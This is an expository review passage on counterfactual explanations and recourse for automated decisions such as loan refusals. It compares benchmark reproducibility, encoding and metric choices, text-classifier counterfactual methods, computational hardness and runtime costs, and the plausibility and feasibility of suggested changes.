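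Methods with perfect validity often changed many columns. On Adult, Growing Spheres changed about 17 columns per person. RBR and ROAR, two methods that aim for advice that survives changes to the model, changed all 51 columns in every successful case, even though the data description lists age and sex as fixed. On COMPAS, several methods changed all seven columns. The data description lists age group, race and sex as fixed, but the paper's discussion calls all seven columns actionable. If the data description is right, some of these successes depended on changes that the benchmark was supposed to forbid. None of the five main scores (validity, proximity, sparsity, plausibility and running time) would detect changes to fixed columns.

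Ahmed and colleagues repeated the COMPAS runs with four random samples to check how stable the results were, and concluded that the variation was minor. The four runs mostly agree with each other, but their average sometimes differs from the main results. CFVAE's validity on the neural network is 0.38 in the main results and 0.77 in the repeated runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. DiCE's average distance on the linear model is 0.35 in one and 1.25 in the other. Drawing different people can't plausibly produce gaps that large, so something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. Until someone finds out what, the fall to 0.38 is weak evidence about CFVAE. LARR's failure on COMPAS is more reliable, because it scored zero in both.

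### Whether published results reproduce

Earlier benchmark libraries included other people's methods without testing whether the code still did what the original papers reported. Ahmed and colleagues tested this by listing each paper's main claims, setting aside mathematical proofs, and running experiments to check the rest. Where a paper gave exact numbers they could compare, they counted a result as reproduced if it fell within 15% of the published one.

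Of the 27 methods, 18 had usable original code and data. Two more had available data but needed a new implementation or new experiments. The other seven had missing code, private data, or software in a programming language that did not fit the framework.

Only three methods had all their testable claims verified: APAS, CFVAE and ProPlace. The appendix, which reports results for each method, marks most other claims as partially verified, a label that covers everything from a close match to a small synthetic demonstration. Fifteen methods had published numbers to compare, and their separate reports add up to 517 matches in 725 comparisons, or 71%.

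| Method | Numbers within 15% | Compared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFVAE | 32 | 32 | 100% |
| APAS | 57 | 58 | 98% |
| ProPlace | 18 | 20 | 90% |
| Argumentative Ensembling | 170 | 198 | 86% |
| EMC-COLS | 59 | 70 | 84% |
| PROBE | 26 | 36 | 72% |
| CVAS | 13 | 18 | 72% |
| CEMSP | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| TReX | 16 | 24 | 67% |
| ROAR | 36 | 72 | 50% |
| CLUE | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| SNS | 17 | 36 | 47% |
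| DiverseDist | 57 | 132 | 43% |
| CFRL | 3 | 7 | 43% |
| Growing Spheres | 1 | 4 | 25% |

The 71% figure needs some care because two papers supply almost half of the 725 numbers. The 15% rule can also be harsh. If the published value is zero, any difference counts as a failure, which explains some of the misses for SNS. In several cases, validity closely matched the published value but the cost of the advice did not. For example, ROAR's average validity generally matched, but its costs often differed. This makes it harder to choose between methods, because so many have high validity that cost is often what distinguishes them.

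The twelve methods with no comparable numbers include the most common baselines: the original method by Wachter and colleagues, DiCE, FACE and REVISE. Ahmed and colleagues ran the Wachter method on a small example and confirmed that the answer crossed the decision threshold. This shows that the idea works, but not that their implementation performs as well as the one in any particular paper. A new method that beats "Wachter" may therefore have beaten a weak implementation.

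A reproduced result also may not carry over to other data. CFVAE matched all 32 of its published numbers, which were all on Adult, and in the main benchmark it had perfect validity on Adult with both models. On COMPAS with the neural network, it failed for at least a fifth of people, even by the more favourable of the two conflicting figures.

### Why the rankings move

#### The model

The clearest case comes from *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, a study that used counterfactuals only as material for an experiment with people. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues trained XGBoost, a common choice for tabular data that combines many small decision trees, on three public datasets. They then ran the counterfactual method CEGP, from the open-source library Alibi, on every test case.

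| Dataset | Test cases | Valid counterfactuals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms (edible or poisonous) | 1,625 | 755 | 46% |
| Obesity levels | 423 | 211 | 50% |
| Heart disease | 60 | 25 | 42% |

CEL also includes CEGP, and its developers do not list CEGP among the methods that fell short on validity. One likely reason for the difference is the type of model. Guidotti notes that CEGP was designed for neural networks, whose output changes smoothly as the input changes, so the search can follow the slope towards a different decision. A tree model's output changes in jumps and is flat in between, so the search has no slope to follow. The type of model probably explains only part of the difference, because the datasets and settings also differed, and CEGP failed on Guidotti's loan applicant even though that model was a neural network. Whatever the cause, near-perfect validity on CEL's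 two kinds of model is a poor guide to what a lender with a tree model should expect.

#### The encoding

Most models need numbers, so researchers have to convert categories such as occupation. The usual way is to give each category its own column, which holds 1 for people in that category and 0 for everyone else. Three benchmarks prepared the Adult dataset differently:

| Benchmark | Columns after conversion | Features held fixed |
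|---|---|---|
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | 20 | Age, sex, race |
| Guidotti | 103 | Age, sex, race, education, marital status, relationship, native country |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 51 | Age, sex |

Pawelczyk and colleagues got down to 20 columns by reducing each categorical feature to two values, the most common one and everything else. In their version, a person's country of origin can only change between "US" and "non-US". Guidotti's version allows many more values but does not let anyone change their country or education. Advice to get a degree therefore counts as a failure in his benchmark and a success in the other two.

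The conversion also affects distance. If the researcher rescales every numerical feature to run from 0 to 1 and measures straight-line distance, as Ahmed and colleagues do, moving someone from the lowest to the highest income in the data adds a distance of 1. Changing occupation turns one column from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, which adds a distance of √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41. Any change of occupation therefore counts as larger than a move across the whole income range.

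The choice of scale can also affect which numerical change counts as smaller. Suppose the lender's data in the loan example run from 0% to 100% utilisation and from 0 to 50 years in a job. If both are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, waiting 14 more years (0.28) is a smaller change than cutting utilisation by 35 points (0.35). In standard deviations, cutting utilisation was the smaller change.

Guidotti found that several distance functions gave comparable results in his experiments, so the choice will not always matter. But his results are averages over many people, so the choice could still change the explanation an individual applicant receives.

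#### The definition of a score

Pawelczyk and colleagues and Ahmed and colleagues both report a score called "yNN", based on a counterfactual's five nearest neighbours, but they define it differently. Pawelczyk and colleagues measure the share of those neighbours that receive the same prediction as the counterfactual, so higher is better, while Ahmed and colleagues measure the average distance to them, so lower is better. A counterfactual far from any real person could get a perfect score under the first definition if its nearest neighbours were all approved. On Give Me Some Credit, where 93% of people are in the favourable class, nearly every method that models the data scored between 0.98 and 1.00 under that definition.

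The way a method encodes features can affect its plausibility score, as in *PAR* (2026), which proposes a fast method for generating recourse. That method works with features grouped into bands, while the methods it is compared with use the raw values. The paper scores each method on its own version of the data, using a separate density model for each version. The probability that someone's income falls in a band is always at least as high as the probability of one exact income within it, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. *FlowCF* (2026) avoids the problem by converting every method's answers back to the original features before scoring them.

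Another difficulty is knowing which cases an average includes. *FlowCF* averages validity over all cases, but sparsity and proximity only over successful ones, which is sensible because a failed counterfactual has no meaningful distance. Ahmed and colleagues' formulas average over all cases, but their reported numbers fit an average over successes. For example, on Adult with the neural network, the Wachter method succeeded for 22 of 50 people and changed 3.773 features on average, which matches 83 changes divided by 22 people.

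Averaging distance only over the people for whom a method succeeded makes methods that fail on hard cases look better. On COMPAS with the neural network, the Wachter method (0.070) and FACE (0.073) had the smallest average distances, but they succeeded for 74% and 84% of people. The smallest average distance among the methods that succeeded for everyone was 0.191. With the linear model, the Wachter method succeeded for everyone, and its average distance was 0.162. The people it missed on the neural network were probably those who needed the largest changes. A fairer comparison would use only the people for whom every method succeeded, or report distance and validity together.

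#### Choosing without a winner

Since no method does best on every score, some researchers have stopped looking for one that does. Stefanowski describes an approach he developed with colleagues that runs several methods for the same person and pools their answers. It discards an answer if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. If several remain, it picks the one closest to a hypothetical answer with the best value on every score. In their experiments, the chosen answers were competitive with those of the best single method. Pooling makes the result less dependent on any one method's weaknesses, but the result still depends on the scores, and an answer such as "no telephone" would probably pass the filter.

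### Text classifiers and language models

Counterfactuals for text can help developers understand a program's decisions. If a program labelled a film review as negative, a developer can look for the smallest edit that makes the label positive. Nobody has to act on the edit, so feasibility matters less, but the new text should read naturally and stay close to the original.

McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, compared five methods for explaining classifications by BERT, a language model. They tested 1,000 examples from each of two tasks, judging whether a sentence from a film review was positive and judging whether a sentence answered a question.

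CLOSS uses the classifier's internals to find the words whose replacement would have the most effect. It changed the label for 96% of the reviews and 99% of the question pairs. FIZLE prompts a language model, here GPT-4-Turbo, to make the edit. Its simpler version changed the label for 88% of the reviews but only 42% of the question pairs, and the version that first identifies important words changed it for 85% and 26%. FIZLE's edits scored as more natural than those of CLOSS, based on how predictable the text was to another language model, but an edit that doesn't change the label is not a counterfactual explanation.

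GPT-4-Turbo is now an old model, and it had only one attempt at each edit. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) presents iFlip, a method that lets the language model try again. iFlip prompts the model for an edit, runs the classifier on it, and stops if the label has changed. Otherwise it returns the failed edit with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words or a written critique. The paper tests iFlip on film reviews (IMDb), news topics (AG News) and pairs of sentences where the classifier judges whether one follows from the other (SNLI). The table shows the share of labels changed when the editor was OLMo2-7B, a small open model.

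| Condition | IMDb | AG News | SNLI, first sentence edited | SNLI, second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, one attempt | 0.585 | 0.308 | 0.305 | 0.404 |
| Repeated attempts, no feedback | 0.964 | 0.742 | 0.508 | 0.778 |
| Repeated attempts, random words flagged | 0.970 | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.764 |
| Repeated attempts, written critique | 0.984 | 0.735 | 0.638 | 0.770 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that feedback generally helps, but the table suggests that most of the gain came from checking each edit against the classifier and trying again. A critique added 13 points when the first SNLI sentence was edited and almost nothing elsewhere, and flagging random words did about as well. Larger models did better on some tasks. With LLaMA3.3-70B and a written critique, iFlip changed 90% of the news labels but only 57% to 68% of the sentence-pair labels. FIZLE changed 42% of the news labels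 with the same model.

Three people also rated their satisfaction with ten news examples on a six-point scale. The average was 5.1 for iFlip, 2.9 for FIZLE and 2.7 for another method. The gap is wide, but three raters and ten examples are too few to show how other readers would respond.

iFlip's extra successes on news articles came with heavier rewriting. In the LLaMA3.3-70B comparison, the similarity between the original and edited articles was 0.53 for iFlip and 0.71 for FIZLE, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. If a model turns a sports report into a business story by replacing most of it, the classifier will change its label, but the developer learns little about which words led to the original label.

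## How much computation an explanation takes

Benchmarks time each method as well as scoring its answers. Published times range from under a second to almost 13 minutes, but they are easy to misread because some cover one person and others a whole batch. Computation can also be measured by how the work grows with the size of the model in the worst case, as in complexity theory, or by how many times a search has to call the model. The number of calls may matter most to a lender that pays another company for access to the model.

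### The worst case

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study models with only yes/no inputs. They ask whether changing at most k of those inputs would change the decision.

Checking whether k changed answers can alter the decision is easy for a single linear threshold unit, which, like the loan score, adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. The method is to calculate how far changing each answer would move the total in the right direction, then change the k answers that move it furthest. If that does not change the decision, no other k changes will, because each input's effect on the total is independent of the others.

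The problem is also easy for decision trees, but Barceló and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete for multilayer neural networks. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method always finds one in a reasonable time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The proof uses vertex cover, the puzzle of finding the smallest set of junctions on a street map where cameras would cover every street from at least one end. The puzzle can be turned into a neural network with one yes/no input per junction, for whether it has a camera. The network has one unit per street, which switches on when neither end of its street has a camera, and a final unit that approves the map only if all of those are off. Starting from a map with no cameras, the smallest change that gets the map approved is the smallest set of cameras that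 covers every street. A fast way to find the closest counterfactual for any network would therefore solve the puzzle quickly too. Ranking the inputs no longer works, because a camera adds less once the neighbouring junctions have their own.

Forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, are hard for a similar reason. A single tree divides all possible inputs into boxes, one per leaf, so a program can find the nearest point in each approved box and keep the closest. In a forest, every combination of leaves, one from each tree, may form a box. A hundred trees with 32 leaves each have 32¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁰. Most of these are empty, but Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada (2023), in *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests*, found more than a million non-empty boxes in forests of only a few trees. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning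 on Multivariate Time Series Data* (2020) includes a proof that the problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) for random forests. The proof uses a more general version of the camera puzzle, in which each street can have more than two places for a camera.

Approximate counterfactuals can also be hard to compute. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee an answer within even an exponentially large factor of the best one, unless every NP problem has an efficient solution. The result applies to the weighted objective of Wachter and colleagues with yes/no inputs, for neural networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models.

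We can infer little from these results about an ordinary loan applicant. They concern the worst case, and Artelt and colleagues point out that the theory leaves continuous features such as income largely unexplored. They accept that heuristics often give useful explanations, and suggest aiming for a reasonable counterfactual instead of the best one. A lender also has records of people the model approves, which the proofs don't assume. Any of these people provides a valid counterfactual, though perhaps one far from the applicant.

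### What each kind of search gives up

Ahmed and colleagues timed their 27 methods on a laptop processor. The table shows their times for the credit dataset, divided by 50 because each time is the total for up to 50 refused people.

| Method | How it searches | Linear model, seconds per person | Neural network, seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-CHVAE | Trained generator | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| FACE | Paths between training cases | 0.02 | 0.02 |
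| Wachter | Gradient | 0.02 | 0.75 |
| Growing Spheres | Random sampling | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| ProPlace | Constraint solver | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| EMC-COLS | Heuristic search | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| DiCE | Gradient, for varied answers | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| PROBE | Gradient, for robust answers | 0.4 | 15 |

**Gradient search** needs a model with a usable gradient and can settle on a poor answer. Ahmed and colleagues write that the Wachter method consistently runs in under a second. In their results, it took under a second for 50 people with a linear model but about 40 seconds with a neural network. The 30% of searches that failed on the neural network probably took up much of that time.

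**Random and genetic searches** try many altered inputs and keep the promising ones. They work on any model that returns a decision, including forests, but do not show whether a closer counterfactual exists.

**Generators** learn from the data how to produce realistic inputs, so most of the computation happens before anyone asks for an explanation. Ahmed and colleagues' timing formula excludes this training. Karimi and colleagues note in their survey that methods that learn a direct mapping to counterfactuals are fast, but fail to find them for some people and handle mixed data poorly. Faster methods can also produce counterfactuals farther from the original input. On the linear credit model, C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were on average 16 times as far from the original as the Wachter method's.

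**Exact solvers** return the closest possible counterfactual and prove that it is the closest. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) describes CPCF, a recent exact solver for forests. If the trees split utilisation only at 30% and 50%, every value between those thresholds leads to the same decision, so CPCF needs to consider only three ranges. It picks a range for each feature and a leaf in each tree, and rules out large groups of combinations without trying each one.

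Khouna and colleagues compared CPCF with OCEAN, an integer-programming method that Parmentier and Vidal introduced in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021). They used ten datasets, eight processor threads, and forests of 100 trees, each at most five questions deep. The table gives the median time to compute an explanation for one person, including setup time.

| Dataset | CPCF | OCEAN | CPCF with a plausibility check | OCEAN with a plausibility check |
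|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 4.6 s | 10.3 s | 10.9 s | 27.0 s |
| German Credit | 3.4 s | 13.9 s | 12.2 s | 50.7 s |
| Credit Card | 3.1 s | 15.7 s | 12.9 s | 39.9 s |
| Spambase (emails) | 11.6 s | 61.9 s | 43.4 s | 106.7 s |

The plausibility check makes the solver reject inputs that a separate model flags as outliers. When the solver ran without the check, between 18% and 96% of CPCF's answers would still have passed it, depending on the dataset. A lender could also stop either method after a few seconds and get its best answer so far, with a limit on how much better the optimum could be.

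These forests are small, with at most 32 leaves per tree. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada tested OCEAN with the same type of distance as Khouna and colleagues, but on an email forest whose trees averaged about 600 leaves. OCEAN had not finished after 500 seconds. The hardware and number of threads also differed between the two studies, but tree size is probably the main reason OCEAN did not finish.

Nearest-case search can only suggest values that a real person in the data has. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada improve on this with a method called LIRE. Suppose the nearest approved applicant has a utilisation of 10%, but the forest would also approve anyone like them below 25%. Nearest-case search would suggest a utilisation of 10% to our applicant, while LIRE would suggest just below 25%. LIRE searches only boxes that contain a real case, so it never searches more boxes than there are cases.

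LIRE took between 0.0001 and 1.3 seconds per case on one processor core. The longest time was for a forest of 1,000 trees with 2,400 features. Where OCEAN finished, LIRE's changes were between 2 and 11 times as large as the smallest possible changes. This comparison may overstate how much worse LIRE's answers are, because the closest answer can lie in a region with no real cases.

Feature tweaking, an older heuristic, can be both slow and unreliable. It changes the input until one tree switches its vote, then checks whether the whole forest's prediction changes too. This can fail because the same change may switch other trees' votes the wrong way (Artelt and Hammer, *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, 2019). In Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada's tests, feature tweaking took about 90 seconds per email, compared with 76 seconds for the exact solver using the same distance measure.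 It found no valid counterfactual for any of the handwritten digits they tried.

### Reading CEL's times

*CEL* reports an average of 11.7 seconds for CCHVAE, the fastest of the seven methods in its comparison, and 474.4 seconds for CEGP, the slowest. It also reports "under 1s" for the Wachter method, which that comparison leaves out.

CEL does not specify whether its times are for one case or a whole test set, but a whole test set is much more likely. The library's example code explains the full test set in a single call. Ahmed and colleagues' version of the same generator took about 0.02 seconds per person, so CEL's version would be roughly 700 times slower if 11.7 seconds were the time for one person.

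The test sets vary in size, so the averages don't give exact times per case. If a test set had 1,000 cases to explain, CCHVAE would take about 0.01 seconds per case and CEGP about 0.5 seconds. At that speed, CEGP could explain 10,000 refusals in about 80 minutes, though CEL's developers call it impractical for large-scale use.

The Wachter figure may also cover a test set. If so, CEL's version is far faster than the one Ahmed and colleagues ran on a neural network, perhaps because it processes many cases at once. The figure doesn't apply to every task. On CEL's regression datasets, where the model predicts a number, the Wachter method averaged 7.4 seconds and CEARM averaged 69.5.

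### Calls to the model

Neither benchmark includes the number of calls to the model among its main scores. This number matters little when the lender runs a small model on its own computers, but calls can be the largest expense when each one costs money.

The number of model calls depends on the lender's access to the model. An exact solver needs the model's parameters but makes no calls, and a company selling access to a model is unlikely to disclose its parameters. Gradient search needs at least one call per step. If the seller returns only a score, the search can estimate the slope by changing each column slightly in turn, which takes 21 calls per step for 20 columns. A search of 500 steps would make 10,500 calls for one applicant. A genetic search that tests 100 candidates in each of 50 rounds would make 5,000.

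Nearest-case search calls the model once for each past case, then needs no further calls for new applicants. At $0.0001 per call, labelling 150,000 records would cost $15. The gradient search would cost $1.05 per applicant, or $10,500 a day for 10,000 refusals. Rate limits can be just as restrictive. At 100 calls a second, the genetic search would take 50 seconds per applicant even if the computation were instant.

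Karimi and colleagues argue that an organisation is unlikely to give an outside explanation provider its training data, its model parameters or even unlimited calls to its model. That would favour running the explanation software in-house.

### When the cost matters

Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people a day and sends each of them an explanation by letter. C-CHVAE takes 0.02 seconds per person, so one laptop would finish the explanations in 200 seconds. DiCE on the neural network takes 7 seconds per person, so the laptop would need 70,000 seconds, or about 19 hours. That is too long to run overnight, but three laptops could finish in six and a half hours.

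Even exact answers are practical to compute for a forest of modest size. CPCF took a median of 12.9 seconds on the Credit Card data with the plausibility check. At that rate, the same lender would need 36 hours on one eight-thread machine, or six hours on six machines. The real total could be higher, because the median doesn't reflect the slowest cases and Khouna and colleagues allowed up to 15 minutes for each.

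Waiting is a bigger problem on a website. Ahmed and colleagues give the example of a portal that responds to a refused applicant immediately, where a delay of 7 or 15 seconds would be noticeable. The lender could compute the first explanation before showing the decision, but if the applicant rules out a suggestion and asks for another, the new one has to be computed while they wait. The faster methods in the table could handle this, and so could LIRE, which can rule out a change by trimming its boxes. Huang and Grote's proposal to let applicants test their own changes needs only one model call per attempt and no search.

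Explanations take more computation for large models and images. Exact solvers scale badly to deep networks, and each step of a gradient search runs the whole model. If each step takes 0.05 seconds, 1,000 steps take 50 seconds. Rewriting documents with a language model adds one call to that model per attempt, so five attempts on each of 10,000 documents would require 50,000 calls.

Saving computing time at the applicant's expense makes little sense for the small tables of personal data used in most benchmarks. If an eight-thread machine rents for $0.40 an hour, the 36 hours of exact search needed each day would cost the lender about $14. In the loan example, the smallest sufficient cut in the applicant's card debt was $3,500. If a quicker method gave an answer 50% larger, the lender would tell her to pay off $5,250.

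## Whether the suggested change is realistic and within the person's reach

An exact search can prove that no smaller change would reverse a refusal, but it can't show that a person like the one in the changed record could exist (plausibility) or that this applicant could become that person (feasibility). Researchers have many scores for plausibility but few ways to measure feasibility, and they sometimes use plausibility as evidence of feasibility. *FCx* (2026), for example, calls feasibility the most critical part of its method but defines it using a test for outliers in the data.

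### How researchers score plausibility

Most scores compare the changed input with the training data. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* uses the average distance to the nearest few training cases, so a suggestion scores well if it is close to several real people. This penalises people who have few similar cases in the data. A lender may have thousands of applicants who earn about $40,000 and a handful who earn $300,000, so an ordinary high earner can score as less plausible than an odd combination of features at a typical income.

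The local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing how crowded the data are around the changed input x′ with how crowded they are around its neighbours:

LOF(x′) = average, over the nearest neighbours z, of density(z) / density(x′).

In the local outlier factor (LOF), density is roughly one divided by the typical distance to the nearest cases. If a changed input lies 0.5 from its nearest cases, and those cases lie about 0.2 from their own neighbours, its LOF is about 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. *ElliCE* (2026) treats a value near 1 as plausible and higher values as more outlier-like. *ACE* (2025) typically discards any counterfactual with an LOF above 1.5.

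Other scores use a trained model. *CEL* estimates how common an input is. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses a denoising autoencoder, a neural network that learns to restore corrupted records. If the network restores a counterfactual badly, the counterfactual is probably unlike the training data. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* also checks whether two separately trained classifiers agree that the counterfactual belongs in the desired class. Their agreement is weaker evidence of plausibility, since both might approve a 24-year-old with sixteen years in the same job.

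*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that implementations usually default to generic distances. Plausibility scores, like proximity scores, then depend on how the researcher scaled the features.

A more serious limitation is that all of these scores describe a population at one moment. In the loan example, the closest change was a rise in income from $40,000 to $68,000, with card utilisation still at 60% and two years in the job. A lender probably has many applicants with that profile, so the suggestion would pass any of the tests above. But few of them will have been earning $40,000 shortly before. Asemota and Hooker (2024) point out in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations* that density only helps verify that a counterfactual could be some observed person, whereas recourse requires that a specific person can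 achieve it. They also warn that if a model uses ethnicity, the densest region may be the ethnic majority's, which would give minorities worse explanations. This fits Pawelczyk and colleagues' finding that methods which model the data often change fixed features such as race.

*Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) notes that some counterfactuals have no feasible path from the applicant's actual features, citing the paper that introduced FACE. FACE looks for a chain of training cases that leads from the applicant to an approved case, with each case close to the next. This rules out suggestions separated from the applicant by a region with no data. But each case in the chain is a different person, and the data don't show whether anyone ever moved from one set of features to the next.

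### Comparing suggestions with changes that people made

Asemota and Hooker replace the snapshot with longitudinal data, which record the same people at two or more times. For each person i, they compute D_i, the change in every feature between two dates. They then score a suggested change by its distance from the s most similar changes in the records:

L(x, x′) = the smallest possible average of ‖(x′ − x) − D_i‖ over s people.

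Averaging over several people keeps one unusual case from making a suggestion look realistic. The method divides each feature by how much it typically changes, so altering a feature that rarely changes adds a lot to the distance.

The changes most similar to a sudden $28,000 rise in the loan applicant's income would probably come from people who moved to a new employer, which reset their years in the job to zero. A suggestion that raises her income but keeps her years in the job the same would therefore score worse than one that also resets them.

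Asemota and Hooker tested the measure on MIMIC-III, a set of hospital records with measurements at admission and four hours later. They trained a random forest on 1,350 features to predict acute respiratory failure, then used DiCE to produce ten counterfactuals for each of 229 patients with that prediction. About half of the counterfactuals changed something immutable, such as the patient's religion or hospital ward. In 74% of them, the distance was so large that they must have changed at least one feature that hardly ever changed in the records. Fewer than a third of the patients received even one counterfactual whose changes had all occurred at least once.

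When Asemota and Hooker let DiCE change only vital signs, every counterfactual passed the test based on longitudinal data, but DiCE found counterfactuals for only 120 of the 229 patients. Most of the improvement came from a person choosing which features could change, and that choice doesn't require longitudinal data. The data did expose unrealistic changes without that person's help.

Asemota and Hooker's other experiment concerns income, which is closer to the usual purpose of recourse. The Adult dataset records each person only once, so they simulated changes over time. They let some people swap careers with someone of similar education, let others gain a qualification before changing career, and made everyone one to ten years older. They then ran the same search algorithm twice on people with low predicted incomes, once minimising distance and the number of changes, and once minimising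 distance and the longitudinal measure.

| Result | $30,000 target, standard | $30,000 target, longitudinal | $50,000 target, standard | $50,000 target, longitudinal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average validity | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| People with no valid counterfactual | 0% | 3% | 2% | 22% |
| Counterfactuals that change an immutable feature | 73% | 0% | 84% | 0% |

The zeros are partly a result of the simulation, which holds race, nationality and marital status fixed. Marital status can change in real life, so the 84% overstates how many suggestions were impossible. The fall in validity is more informative, because it suggests much of the standard method's success at the higher target depended on changes people couldn't make.

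One example is a 33-year-old Black woman who has never married and works as a federal executive. The standard method's top two suggestions were to become a 38-year-old white husband or a 39-year-old wife from Scotland. The longitudinal method suggested jobs in transport, but the model still predicted an income below $50,000. That method did find valid answers for a 37-year-old white married man, but one made him 53, sixteen years older, although nobody in the simulation aged by more than ten years. The measure penalizes unusual changes but doesn't rule them out.

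Longitudinal data also don't show why people changed. Asemota and Hooker caution that a change isn't worth recommending just because others have made it, and that people who receive advice may change differently from people who don't. A divorce or an inheritance can improve a credit record, but neither is sensible advice. They conclude that even a plausible suggestion, such as a new career, may be out of reach for a particular person because of education, location or personal circumstances.

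### Assumptions hidden in the advice

*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists four assumptions that such advice depends on. Its argument applies to both counterfactuals and reason codes, the short lists of factors that US lenders give to people they refuse.

**A change in a feature may not correspond to one clear action.** "Increase your income" could mean asking for a raise, working more hours or finding a new job, and each has different side effects. In the loan example, a new job at $68,000 resets the applicant's years in the job to zero and leaves her just short of approval, at −0.2. She would need a salary of $72,000, or $68,000 and a card balance $500 lower. If she instead stays in her job and gets a $3,000 raise every year, her score rises by 0.25 a year, and she qualifies in the sixth year with an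 income well below $68,000. Barocas and colleagues show the same contrast in a diagram with two features, where the new job falls short of the decision boundary and waiting for a raise crosses it.

People can also change a feature in ways that the lender didn't intend. The applicant owes $6,000 on cards with a combined limit of $10,000. If her card company raises the limit to $24,000, her utilisation falls to 25% and the lender approves her, although she has repaid nothing.

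**The training data determine which change counts as closest.** In the loan example, the standard deviations are $35,000 for income and 7 years for time in the job, so $5,000 of income counts the same as one year. If another lender used the same score but its applicants' incomes had a standard deviation of only $15,000, the $28,000 rise would be at a distance of 1.9, and the cut in card utilisation, at 1.4, would become the closest change. The two lenders would give the applicant different advice even though her circumstances and the scoring rule were the same.

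*Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) responds to Barocas and colleagues by deriving a distance from the distribution of the data. This may produce more realistic counterfactuals, but the scale still comes from the data, so the two lenders could still disagree. Barocas and colleagues would prefer to measure changes by how much money, effort or time they take. They accept that this differs between people and is therefore hard to calculate automatically.

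**Counterfactual explanations treat the decision as separate from the rest of the person's life.** Advice to stay longer with the current employer might help someone get a loan but still be bad for them if they are about to take a job with better health insurance. A higher income, by contrast, has benefits beyond the loan and may be worth more effort than the distance formula implies. A person's other plans may also lead them to change a feature that the explanation left out, a risk that Ustun and colleagues acknowledged.

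Counterfactual advice assumes that the model is stable, moves in one direction and gives a yes or no. The next section covers changes to the model. If a model moves in one direction, going further along the recommended path never counts against the applicant. Without that property, a lender's model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five, and an applicant who waited too long would lose her chance. Lenders can prevent this by constraining the model, and a simple weighted sum like the loan score has the property automatically. The yes-or-no assumption is harder to fix because lenders also set interest rates, and advice on how to get a high-interest loan may be useless to someone who would only accept a low rate.

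Firms could try to make their suggestions more realistic by offering several options, letting people experiment with changes, or asking them what they can do. Barocas and colleagues consider these the most promising remedies, but argue that someone who received enough answers could reconstruct the model, so firms are unlikely to allow much exploration. Huang and Grote propose limiting the number of attempts, which would reduce that risk. Asking applicants about their health, family and plans could make the advice more suitable, but it would give the lender private information that it could use for its own benefit, a problem Barocas and colleagues call an autonomy paradox.

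They also suggest collecting longitudinal data on how earlier applicants reached a favourable decision. A lender may already have some of this data in its records of people who reapplied after a refusal. Those records would miss anyone who gave up, so they would probably make recourse look easier than it is.

### Working out the side effects

Causal recourse addresses the assumption that one feature can change while the rest stay fixed. Karimi and colleagues prove that someone who changes only the features listed in a counterfactual will, in general, reach the state it describes if and only if those features have no effect on any others. Otherwise, she has to keep the affected features from changing, which could be difficult, or impossible if she would need to keep two years of seniority while changing employer.

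The calculation has three steps. It uses the person's current data to work out what is particular to her, replaces the equation for the feature that she changes, and then recomputes everything that depends on it. Suppose that, in the loan example, people with higher incomes carry less card debt according to this equation:

utilisation = u − 0.3 × income in $1,000.

The applicant has an income of 40 and a utilisation of 60, so her personal term u is 72. If her current employer gives her a raise, the score becomes

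0.05 × income − 0.04 × (72 − 0.3 × income) + 0.2 − 1.2,

which reaches zero at an income of about $62,600. The side effect on her debt saves her more than $5,000 compared with the standard counterfactual.

But suppose people in her position tend to spend more on their cards after a raise, so that the 0.3 has the opposite sign. Her personal term is then 48, and she would need about $76,800. If the lender assumed the first equation and told her to aim for $62,600, her score would be −0.54 and the lender would refuse her again. The scoring rule is the same in both cases and both equations fit her current record exactly, so the right advice depends on information that her file doesn't contain.

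Karimi and colleagues' exact calculation requires the correct equation for every feature and assumes that no hidden factor affects several features at once. Illness, for example, could reduce someone's income and increase their card debt. The data would then link lower income to higher debt, but a raise wouldn't reduce the debt as much as that link suggests. Asemota and Hooker consider establishing causes among dozens or hundreds of features largely intractable. In their survey, Karimi and colleagues list further assumptions behind most work, including that only the person's own actions change their features and that nobody reports false information.

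*RealAC* (Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026), a newer method, doesn't require a causal model. It uses mutual information to measure how strongly each pair of features is related. Mutual information is zero when knowing one feature gives no information about the other. The method then searches for counterfactuals in which the pairs are about as strongly related as in the original records. This can discourage suggestions that break a familiar pattern, such as more steps with no increase in distance walked.

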